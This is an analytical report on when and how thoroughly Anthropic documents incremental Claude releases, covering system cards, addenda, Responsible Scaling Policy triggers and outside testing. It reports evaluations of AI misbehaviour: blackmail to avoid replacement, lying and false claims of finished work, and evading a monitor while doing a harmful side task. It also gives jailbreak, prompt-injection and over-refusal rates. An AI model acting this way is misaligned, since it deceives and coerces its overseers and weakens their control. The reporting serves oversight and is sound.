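# When and how thoroughly Anthropic documents incremental Claude releases

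## What a system card is and when Anthropic's policy requires full testing

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports what a model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and why it decided to release the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, publishes system cards for its models and called them "model cards" until 2025. Many Claude releases are improved versions of already released models, and for some of these Anthropic published only a short supplement to an older card. Whether it had to publish more depends largely on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which since September 2023 has set out how Anthropic tests for catastrophic risk and which safeguards the results require. Anthropic (2023) defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

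### Cards, addenda and snapshots

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the card for three models released in March 2024, is a typical example. It opens with the uses that Anthropic intends, discourages and forbids. It then covers the sources of the training data, the training process, the security around the models, many benchmark scores, and the catastrophic-risk assessments that Anthropic committed to in its RSP. Anthropic now also publishes summaries of its cards on a website, the Transparency Hub. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports there on about 4,100 simulated sessions that a second AI model reviewed for lying, flattery and false claims of finished work. Another test measured whether Sonnet 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it.

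Customers read a system card to decide what they can safely let the model do. In 2024 Anthropic told them that Claude could support a lawyer or a doctor but should not be deployed in place of one. In 2026 it gave more exact information. For example, a firm might use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to read incoming email, where an attacker can hide instructions. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with two government institutes, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. The rate for its successor, Haiku 5.5, was 7.1%, which gives the firm a reason to switch.

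Outside researchers cannot rerun the tests that Anthropic keeps in-house, so the system card is much of their evidence on whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic accepts this use, and gives "to enable examination of our actions" as a reason for publishing in the RSP. More recently, regulators have become readers too. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and a card is an obvious place for an official to check whether a developer followed its framework.

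An addendum is a shorter document in which the developer reports on a new model and refers to an earlier card for methods and background. Anthropic attached its June and October 2024 addenda to the Claude 3 card, whose front page has a dated note for each. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), on Claude Opus 4.1, is a separate 22-page document that supplements the Claude 4 card of May 2025. Either way, readers need both documents. For example, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on a test of "creative biology", against 0.47 for Opus 4, but readers have to look in the older card to learn how the test works.

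A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. Two snapshots can share a public name, as when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version under the same name that October. Test results are for a specific snapshot, so readers of a system card need to know which one Anthropic tested. Sometimes the tested version differs slightly from the released one. For one experiment in the Opus 4.1 addendum, on whether a model would resort to blackmail to avoid replacement, Anthropic used in-training models "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones.

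### What makes a release incremental

Anthropic calls the improvements in Opus 4.1 "incremental". The word can refer to the version number, the amount of new training or the measured gain in capability, and a release can be incremental in one of these senses but not in another.

The version number is the weakest guide, since Anthropic chooses it. The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same number, while Opus went from 4 to 4.1 and Haiku went from 4.5 to 5.5. The amount of new training would be more informative, but outsiders seldom learn it. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic gave no figure and wrote only that, because of how it had built the model, it expected it to behave much like Opus 4.

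Opus 4.1's measured gain over Opus 4 was small, in line with the small change in version number. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4. It also solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, up from 16. It did worse on some research tasks. For example, its best speedup in an exercise on optimizing low-level code was about 58-fold, compared with 73-fold for Opus 4.

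Haiku 5.5 is harder to classify. It made large gains over Haiku 4.5, as the prompt-injection figures show, but Anthropic found it less capable on most of its tests than Claude Opus 5, a larger and slightly older model. Customers care most about the comparison with the predecessor, but for catastrophic risk the comparison with the strongest models matters more, because the worry is that a new model can do something dangerous that no tested model could do. Whether a release is "incremental" therefore depends on the reference model, the earlier model against which the developer compares it.

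### The rule for full testing

Anthropic built the RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In the first version, Anthropic put systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program, at ASL-1 and its own models of the time at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early autonomous abilities. Since October 2024, the levels have referred to sets of safeguards rather than models. A model that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon needs ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic activated those safeguards for some models in May 2025.

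All this works only if Anthropic notices when a model comes near such a threshold, so the policy needs a rule on when to test. In 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a new technique that gives the same result as doubling the computation doubles effective compute.

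With version 2.0, in October 2024, the schedule became a trigger. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment and go on to a comprehensive one only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions is enough:

- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, the model shows a gain worth four times the effective compute or more.
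- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. (Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, for instance through better prompts or software tools.)

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, may also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Anthropic left this provision out when it restated the rule in the Opus 4.1 addendum. For a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4.1 came out, used the same wording. That wording remained until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports.

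For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to map the ways someone could use the model to cause catastrophic harm and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Testers also have to try versions without safety training, because a thief could remove it. They must add informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. The assessment should "ideally" take about a month from when the model becomes notably more capable. The findings go into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use to make their decision.

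Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it extended the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and it presented the longer interval as a way to avoid rushed work. That argument is reasonable, but the change also relaxed a deadline that the company had just missed.

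In 2023 Anthropic paired its testing interval, a fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer. Tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern, so a model that narrowly passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two thirds of that level. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the interval but dropped the buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise one. That was probably true, but dropping the buffer removed the margin that had explained why a fourfold interval was small enough.

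The six-month condition is especially important for upgrades because they can come entirely from fine-tuning, and gains from fine-tuning may barely register as effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It acknowledges that it has no metric yet for gains from later fine-tuning, so it counts them in calendar time. On a plain reading, even a trivial update would need a comprehensive assessment if it came seven months after the last such assessment.

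Anthropic's estimate of past progress roughly indicates which condition is met first. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, combining 4.2-fold growth from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. At that rate, effective compute quadruples in a little under five months, so the compute condition is met before the time condition. The order reverses if improvements after training are excluded, because growth is then about 12-fold a year and quadrupling takes nearly seven months. These are averages for the whole field and may not fit any particular Claude model.

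The policy compares a new model with the "last model" to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so increases in effective compute accumulate across releases that aren't fully assessed. Suppose that Anthropic fully assesses a model and then releases three updates within six months, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.6. The third update would have about 4.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model.

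| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model | Comprehensive assessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.6 | 1.6 | No |
| Second update | 1.6 | 2.56 | No |
| Third update | 1.6 | 4.096 | Yes |

The third update passes the threshold of four when it is compared with the last fully assessed model. If each update were compared only with the release before it, none would come near four, and a company could release any number of updates without a full test. A partial or automated check therefore must not reset the baseline. If Anthropic ran a few quick tests on the second update and then treated it as the new starting point, the third would again count as a gain of 1.6.

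In this example, a small measurement error could change whether Anthropic has to run an assessment. If it put each gain at 1.5 instead of 1.6 and multiplied the three together, it would get 3.375 and no assessment would be required. Testing the third update directly against the fully assessed model avoids compounding these small errors. The result is still an estimate, and Anthropic calls the measurement of effective compute "an open research question".

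### Testing, publishing and publishing by release day

A company can be required to test a model without being required to publish the results, or required to publish them but not by the day of release. People who complain about a thin or late system card can easily confuse these requirements.

The RSP required Anthropic to test a model beyond the preliminary check only if the model was notably more capable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, and it described the automated tests it ran anyway as voluntary. The rule covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not require tests for political bias or child safety, which fill many pages of a system card.

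In every version of its policy from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic promised to publish model cards for "significant new models". The policy does not define "significant", so Anthropic had to judge whether an upgrade deserved a card, an addendum or neither. In October 2024 Anthropic also promised to release key information on the evaluation and deployment of its models, including summaries of the related Capability Reports. These reports document comprehensive assessments, so if an update did not need a comprehensive assessment, there was no new report to summarize.

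The first version of the RSP was openly lenient about timing. Anthropic would share evaluation results after deployment "where possible", sometimes in the initial card and sometimes later if a delay served "a broad safety interest". From October 2024, Anthropic was to publish the summaries "when we deploy a model", which is the closest the RSP came to requiring publication on release day. But "when" does not name a day, and the requirement covered only the summaries, not the whole card. A card for a significant new model that appeared some weeks late would not clearly have broken the policy. Releasing a model after a comprehensive assessment without any public summary would have been much harder to defend.

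Under the RSP as it stood through 2025, Anthropic could have none of these duties for a small update between two full assessments. Any obligation to document such a release would have had to come from a statute or a promise made elsewhere.

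## 2023 to June 2024: the first model cards and the first addendum

Anthropic announced Claude 2 on July 11, 2023, two months before it had an RSP, and gave it a full card. *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* reports results from tests of safety, alignment and capability. It focuses on Claude 2 but also includes scores for two older models, Claude 1.3 and the smaller Claude Instant 1.1. In the card's abstract, Anthropic described Claude 2 as "a continuous evolution" from its early assistants. A year later, Anthropic gave nearly the same description of a new model as its reason for not writing a full card.

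### Claude 2 and its updates

In one safety test in the card, Anthropic gave Claude 2 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Gizmodo reported in its story on the release that Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of them, or about 1.2%. It also complained that Anthropic revealed little about the training data. Since Gizmodo's story drew on the card, Anthropic probably published the card at launch or soon afterward. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), reports harmlessness only in relative terms, with Claude 2 twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses.

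On August 9, Anthropic released Claude Instant 1.2, an update to its faster and cheaper model. It claimed significant gains in math, coding, reasoning and safety in *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* (2023). According to Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Instant 1.2 which hallucinates less than other models*, the score on a Python coding benchmark rose from 52.8% to 58.7% and the score on grade-school math from 80.9% to 86.7%, while a few other scores fell slightly. No model card or appendix for Instant 1.2 is known, though Anthropic may have published one. Anthropic did include some bias results for the model as a comparison in the Claude 3 card in March 2024, after businesses had been using Instant 1.2 for about seven months.

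Anthropic announced Claude 2.1 on November 21, 2023, in *Introducing Claude 2.1*, and described the changes in a separate document, the two-page, undated *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. Anthropic said it wrote an appendix because Claude 2.1 was "not a new base model". A base model is the product of pretraining, before fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The June 2024 addendum was therefore the first document with that name, but not the first supplement to a Claude model card.

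The appendix covers only the two things Anthropic had set out to improve, honesty and the use of long documents. In one honesty test, Anthropic asked 150 factual questions, many too obscure for the model to answer, and scored wrong answers separately from expressions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2 to express uncertainty. On questions about long documents, it gave 30% fewer incorrect answers. The appendix has no results on harmful prompts, bias or catastrophic risk, although the RSP had been in force for two months.

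The stated reason is fairly good for some of these omissions. A model with the same base probably knows about as much biology as before, so its ability to help with a weapon shouldn't change much. The reason is weaker for behavior, which fine-tuning can change a great deal. In the honesty results, for example, Claude 2.1 declined to answer far more often than Claude 2. A customer would reasonably want to know whether it also refused harmless requests more often.

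With Claude 2.1, Anthropic increased the amount of text that Claude could take in at once to 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, and wrote that the update helped Claude use all of it "without making mistakes". Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* later reported that, on one test, the model could retrieve a single sentence from a text of that length only 27% of the time, and that a small change to the prompt raised this to 98%. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, linked to the post on December 6, about two weeks after the launch, and explained that the changed prompt ended with the opening words of an answer, which introduced the most relevant sentence. The model had the ability all along, but customers who used an ordinary prompt could have had much worse results on long documents than the appendix suggested.

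### The 2023 voluntary commitments

Ten days after the launch of Claude 2, Anthropic and six other companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit "to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

- the safety evaluations, except for dangerous-capability details that would be irresponsible to disclose
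- significant limitations that affect which uses are appropriate
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to be more powerful than GPT-4 and Claude 2, among others listed in the text. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes this explicit focus on frontier models as one of the announcement's notable features.

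Whether a minor version is in scope therefore depends on its power, not its version number. Claude Instant 1.2 was clearly out of scope because it was weaker than Claude 2. Claude 2.1 was almost certainly out of scope too, since Anthropic described it as similar to Claude 2 in most respects and did not claim in the appendix that it was more powerful than GPT-4.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is a harder case because "current" in the text could mean either July 2023 or the date of each release. The model easily beat the systems on the 2023 list, but the comparison with its contemporaries was closer. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.4% to 53.6%), but lower on a math benchmark (71.1% to 76.6%). Deciding which model was more powerful "overall" would therefore require judgment.

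A later version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) from September, would have settled the matter. It compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one, and Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its previous best. But the September version came with a second round of pledges, which the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Anthropic had signed in the first round. Anthropic seems to have mixed up the two versions, since its June 2024 addendum dates the commitments to July 2023 but links to the September one.

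Anthropic's web page *Model reporting and information sharing* made a broader promise to release model cards "as part of all future model releases", with no exception for small updates. The page is undated, but it lists the Claude 2 card as the most recent, so it dates from between July 2023 and March 2024 and could be older or newer than Claude 2.1. If the page came first, Anthropic kept its promise for Claude 2.1 only if a two-page appendix counts as a model card.

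### The Claude 3 card as parent document

For Claude 3, Anthropic carried out what it called the "first full test" of its evaluation process under the RSP. The Claude 3 card reports results in three areas of catastrophic risk. Anthropic tested Opus, the largest of the three models, in a version that refused fewer requests, and applied the conclusion to Sonnet and Haiku too.

Anthropic tested Opus's autonomy with five tasks, such as writing a worm that spreads between unprotected machines or setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Opus would reach the warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it completed it in at least one attempt out of ten. It failed at least three of the five, although it completed a simplified version of the fake service task. Anthropic said most of the failures happened because Opus lacked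 persistence and creativity, invented facts, made simple mistakes and couldn't debug errors.

In the biology tests, Anthropic compared people who could use Claude with people who could use only Google. The threshold was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy on questions relevant to bioweapons. Claude made people slightly more accurate and faster without safeguards, and made no difference with them. In the hacking tests, Opus scored 30% on one task that involved finding a vulnerability, but it needed substantial hints. Expert advisers who read the transcripts were not concerned.

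Anthropic acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. It ran fewer than ten attempts at some tasks. Opus also did worse than Claude 2.1 on some questions about biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had not brought out Opus's full ability. Anthropic wrote that the results "do not comprehensively rule out risk".

The card also covers less extreme harms. Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts that combined text with images, and Sonnet to 375. Anthropic published scores on two bias tests. One measures whether the model's recommendations change with a person's race, gender or age, for example when it is asked whether a patient with kidney disease should get priority for a transplant.

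### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum

The next document was the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which Anthropic added to the Claude 3 card on June 20, 2024. It is eight pages long with references, and about one page is on catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that it was providing an addendum rather than a new card because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". In the same paragraph, it wrote that the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus.

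Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved greatly on Opus in some areas. On an internal test that required fixing bugs in real open-source software or adding features to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. The new model also made better decisions about what to refuse. It correctly refused 96.4% of toxic requests in one dataset, compared with 92.0% for Opus, and wrongly refused 1.7% of harmless requests in another, compared with 8.3% for Opus.

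Anthropic tested the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack and to act autonomously, even though the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute at which the RSP called for the full set of tests. Anthropic described this testing as going beyond what the policy formally required. It did not mention that the RSP also called for testing every three months. About three months had passed since the launch of Claude 3. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a nearly final version before release, and METR, a nonprofit that studies the autonomous abilities of AI systems, did an initial exploration of the model.

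The addendum included very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it had observed "an increase in capabilities in risk-relevant areas" compared with Opus and that the model had stayed below every threshold. It gave neither the thresholds nor the scores, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to any threshold.

| | Claude 3 card, March 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
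| Approximate length | 146,000 characters | 20,000 characters |
| Catastrophic risks tested | Biology, hacking, autonomous replication | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; autonomy |
| Warning thresholds | Stated for each area | Set in advance but not stated |
| Results on these risks | Some figures, with descriptions of successes and failures | No threshold exceeded; no scores |
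| Bias tests | Two, with scores | None |
| Outside testing of catastrophic risks | Expert advisers, no organization named | UK AI Safety Institute and METR, without their findings |

In June, Anthropic tested for more kinds of weapons and named outside testers, but it published much less about its own findings or theirs.

### Family membership as a reason

There is a good case for Anthropic's approach. Much of a card covers things that hardly change between releases, such as prohibited uses, data collection and computer security, and repeating them in a new document would not help readers. For catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have relied on the sixfold safety buffer in its policy at the time. Opus had stayed below the warning thresholds, so a model with less than four times Opus's effective compute should still have been short of the dangerous level. Anthropic did not base its decision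 on that calculation, since it tested the new model and let a government institute test it too.

But only the compute calculation supports the conclusion in this argument. Family membership adds nothing, because a family is a group of models that Anthropic chooses to market together, and its members can behave very differently. Opus wrongly refused 8.3% of the harmless requests mentioned above, while Claude 3 Sonnet refused 36.6%. In March, Anthropic could reasonably apply the Opus results to Sonnet and Haiku because those untested models were weaker than Opus. In June the new model was stronger than Opus, so Opus's inability to do something dangerous was no longer good evidence that the new model couldn't do it.

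The compute calculation relied on an estimate of effective compute growth that Anthropic did not publish, and on earlier test results that Anthropic had already admitted might underestimate Opus. Those results were also least informative where the new model had improved most. Opus had failed the autonomy tasks largely because it gave up and couldn't debug its own errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its large gain, from 38% to 64%, on a coding test that lets a model run its code and correct it repeatedly. Anthropic described its new autonomy test as similar to this coding test, so the gain is the closest thing in the addendum to a published result on autonomy.

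The new tests also weaken the case for a short document. Anthropic wrote that it had refined its threat models and designed "new and better evaluations" since Claude 3, so readers who looked up the methods in the Claude 3 card would have found thresholds for different tests. Anthropic could probably have published the new thresholds, since it had published thresholds in all three areas three months earlier, though the need for secrecy may justify withholding some details about weapons.

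Family membership thus justified leaving out the background but not the results. One more page with the thresholds and scores would have let readers check the main safety claim. The missing bias scores matter less. Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had scored about the same as Claude 2.1 on the discrimination test, so a large change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unlikely, though only a new test could have confirmed this.

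## October 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept the name of the June model. It was much better at coding, and it could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. Anthropic offered this ability to developers as a public beta and warned in its launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The post also announced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model that customers could not use yet.

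Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers both models in 14 pages, including references and two pages of computer-use examples. Anthropic refers readers to two earlier documents, the Claude 3 card for the refusal tests and the June addendum for one of the coding tests.

### Capability gains

Anthropic tested computer use on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web browsers, office programs and other software. The upgraded Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks with 15 steps for each, and 22% with up to 50 steps and a better prompt. People complete about 72%, and the next-best AI system had scored 7.8%. The margins of error are wide for individual types of task. On operating-system tasks, for example, the score fell from 54.2% to 41.7% with the extra steps, a difference well within the margins.

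The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, up from 33.4%. That 15.6-point gain is larger than the 11.2-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, which came with a new version number. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the October gain was the smaller of the two, at 14 points (from 64% to 78%) compared with 26 in June. The October release was a substantial upgrade on both tests. General knowledge hardly changed, and on one version of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the score went from 90.4% to 90.5%.

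To test for ordinary misuse, Anthropic's safety staff attacked both models in fourteen policy areas, such as child safety and election integrity, and in six languages: English, Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Anthropic reported that harm rates for the upgraded Sonnet were similar to the old model's but slightly better, though it did not publish the rates. It also disclosed that both new models struggled with nuanced requests and with requests framed as fiction, role-play or art.

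Anthropic also trained both models to resist prompt injection and built its own test sets for it. It sensibly advised customers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine, limit the model's access to sensitive data and the internet, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. But it didn't report how often attacks succeeded, so customers couldn't tell how risky it was to skip those precautions. They needed that number more than before, because a model that browses the web can come across hostile instructions on any page.

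### The refusal results

The addendum has a table on how often the models refuse requests. Two of its three tests use WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The third uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat prompts correctly refused | 96.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
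| Harmless WildChat prompts wrongly refused | 11.0% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts wrongly refused | 1.7% | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The upgraded Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on two of the three tests. The share of toxic prompts it did not refuse tripled, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Both new models refused fewer toxic prompts than any of the four older Claude models in the table. Anthropic described the datasets and referred readers to the Claude 3 card for the methods, but did not comment on the results. Elsewhere in the addendum, it discussed the improvements in coding, image understanding and customer service at some length.

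The change may still have been an improvement overall. Out of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless WildChat prompts, the upgraded model would refuse 72 fewer of the toxic ones and wrongly refuse 57 fewer of the harmless ones. Most customers send far more harmless requests than toxic ones, so they would probably notice the drop in wrongful refusals more. A model can also respond to a toxic prompt harmlessly, for instance by calming an angry user. That could explain why the red team found slightly lower harm rates even though refusals fell, but readers can't check this without the rates.

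A more permissive model should wrongly refuse fewer harmless prompts on XSTest too, so a general shift toward permissiveness does not explain the result there. The upgrade seems to have changed which requests the model refuses as well as how many. Anthropic gave no margins of error for this table, so the XSTest difference could partly be due to chance. A short explanation would have helped customers who had chosen the June model for its caution.

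### Catastrophic-risk results without scores

Anthropic tested the upgraded Sonnet in the three areas of catastrophic risk that its policy covered, and it reported the results only in words.

| Area | What Anthropic tested | What it reported | Related scores elsewhere in the addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Knowledge, and help for people without expertise | Improvement in knowledge and skills | None |
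| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Improvement on "certain types" of challenges | None |
| Autonomy | Software engineering tasks | Greater proficiency | SWE-bench Verified and the internal coding test |

Anthropic concluded from these results that the model did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and wrote in the launch post that the ASL-2 standard remained appropriate. As in June, it published no thresholds. It reported that the model had become more capable in every area of concern, but not by how much or how close it had come to the next level. Readers can roughly estimate this for autonomy, because Anthropic treated software engineering as an early sign of autonomous ability and published two coding scores, but for weapons and hacking they have to rely on Anthropic's conclusions.

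The wording also makes it hard to tell what kind of assessment this was. Anthropic repeatedly called the testing "comprehensive", the word its week-old RSP used for the full set of required tests. It did not say until the end of the safety section that the two models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol". A reader who stopped earlier could easily think that Anthropic had done the full assessment and was required to publish a summary of a Capability Report.

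Anthropic did not explain why the models had not triggered the protocol. They may well have been below the fourfold increase in effective compute. The six-month condition is harder to rule out, because the full Claude 3 assessment was more than seven months old. A new assessment was due if the six months ran from that one, but not if they ran from the June tests or a later internal round. Anthropic should have stated the starting point in the addendum.

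Anthropic assessed the risks of computer use with arguments instead of test results. It argued that operating a screen adds little to weapons risk if the model lacks the necessary knowledge and skills. On autonomy, it reasoned that dangerous software engineering does not depend on using a mouse. It accepted that computer use might help novice hackers run attack scripts, but expected that people who needed this much help would lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat.

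The hacking argument is the weakest of the three because the model might supply some of the missing knowledge itself. The argument holds only if the model is mediocre at hacking, and Anthropic had published no hacking scores.

### The joint government report

Before the upgraded Sonnet's release, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart (UK AISI) both tested the model and gave Anthropic their findings. Four weeks after the release, on November 19, 2024, they published hacking scores in a long technical report and a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results of parallel tests on a model. The addendum names both institutes as testers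 but omits their findings.

The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had experts probe it by hand and tried to jailbreak it. They ran many of the same tests on the June Sonnet.

| Test | June Sonnet | October Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK, 29 tasks, ten attempts each) | 82% | 90% |
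| Hacking tasks for a security apprentice (UK, 14 tasks, ten attempts each) | 29% | 36% |
| Hacking competition tasks (US, 40 tasks, average of single attempts) | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US, 9 tasks; 100% is the best human result) | 46% | 57% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 64% | 66% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 29% | 47% |

Most of the hacking differences are small. On apprentice tasks, for instance, the gap is five solved out of 14 instead of four. Of the 40 competition tasks, the upgraded model solved 32.5% in at least one of ten attempts, and the best other model solved 35%. US AISI judged the differences on those tasks to be smaller than the measurement error. The largest hacking gain was in exploiting known kinds of flaws at the easiest level, where the success rate rose from 59% to 82%.

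UK AISI also had experts help the model with tasks it had failed. One task required exploiting three vulnerabilities. The model consistently found two but could not exploit the central cryptographic flaw, even with hints. In another task, it failed to write a working attack even after the experts gave it the strategy and part of the code. It failed all three tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above. These results support Anthropic's argument about hacking and computer use better than anything in the addendum does.

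One of the software tasks closely resembles a task in the Claude 3 card, in which the model builds a fake copy of Anthropic's service. The October Sonnet succeeded in 20% of attempts, and the June Sonnet in 50%. There were so few attempts that the decline may not be real, but the result shows that an upgraded model does not improve on every risky task.

In biology, US AISI compared the model with human experts on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The model did much worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on data tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored slightly higher than the experts when it could write and run Python code, and significantly lower when it could not. An assessment without tools would therefore have understated what a user could get from the model.

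The results on safeguards were the most worrying. UK AISI took a jailbreak it had tuned on the June model and used it unchanged on the October one. On a set of harmful questions, the June model complied 98.7% of the time and the October model 77.8%. But an attacker can try again, and within five attempts the October model complied with 97.8% of the questions. When the model acted as an agent with software tools, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

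The October model was more vulnerable than its predecessor to one of two other public attacks (60.7% compliance within five attempts, compared with 35.7%) and less vulnerable to the other (19% within twenty attempts, compared with 53%). US AISI found that variants of public jailbreaks got the model to comply with most harmful requests. Both institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. The institutes tested the safeguards built into the model, and a company can add others, such as the classifiers Anthropic had developed to detect misuse of the computer use feature.

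A customer could not have anticipated these figures from the addendum. They also matter for catastrophic risk, because if determined users can get around the model's refusals, safety depends on the model lacking dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published no scores for those abilities.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and cautioned against reading them as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. They had tested a pre-release version for a limited time and had spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost, so a persistent user might get more out of the model. They had also adapted their test software mainly to the two Sonnets, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less reliable. UK AISI also reported some faulty data in its software tests.

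The biology results have a larger gap. US AISI tested practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons, and UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. The report does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. The institutes did not compare their scores with Anthropic's thresholds, so even a reader with both documents could not confirm the ASL-2 decision.

### METR's assessment

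Anthropic wrote in the addendum that METR had also assessed the upgraded model, but it gave no findings. Two days after the launch, METR's Beth Barnes showed some preliminary results in a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions* (2024), comparing the model with human experts on AI research tasks such as making code run more efficiently.

When each model had one long attempt at a task, the October Sonnet did not do much better than the June one. METR then split the eight hours of computing time into half-hour attempts and kept the best result. Both models improved, and the October model improved more. The measured size of an upgrade can therefore depend on how the tester divides the model's time, and a quick check using only the first method could have missed much of the difference.

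Barnes did not think that computer use made models much more dangerous, because a capable model can do nearly everything through code and text commands. Her view agrees with Anthropic's argument about autonomy. She was less comfortable with METR's own position, because it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no authority to warn people about a problem. When asked how AI companies could help, she said they could publish their evaluations and results and give METR more access.

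By February 2025, METR was using the two Sonnets as reference points for other models. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), it rated DeepSeek-V3 level with the June Sonnet and below the October one on dangerous autonomous capabilities. That ranking agrees with Anthropic's unquantified statement that autonomy had increased. METR published it almost four months after customers had started using the October Sonnet.

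### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite timing problem, because Anthropic documented it almost two weeks before customers could use it. Anthropic published the documentation on October 22 and planned to release the model by the end of the month, but customers got it on November 4 (Amazon, 2024; Willison, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*).

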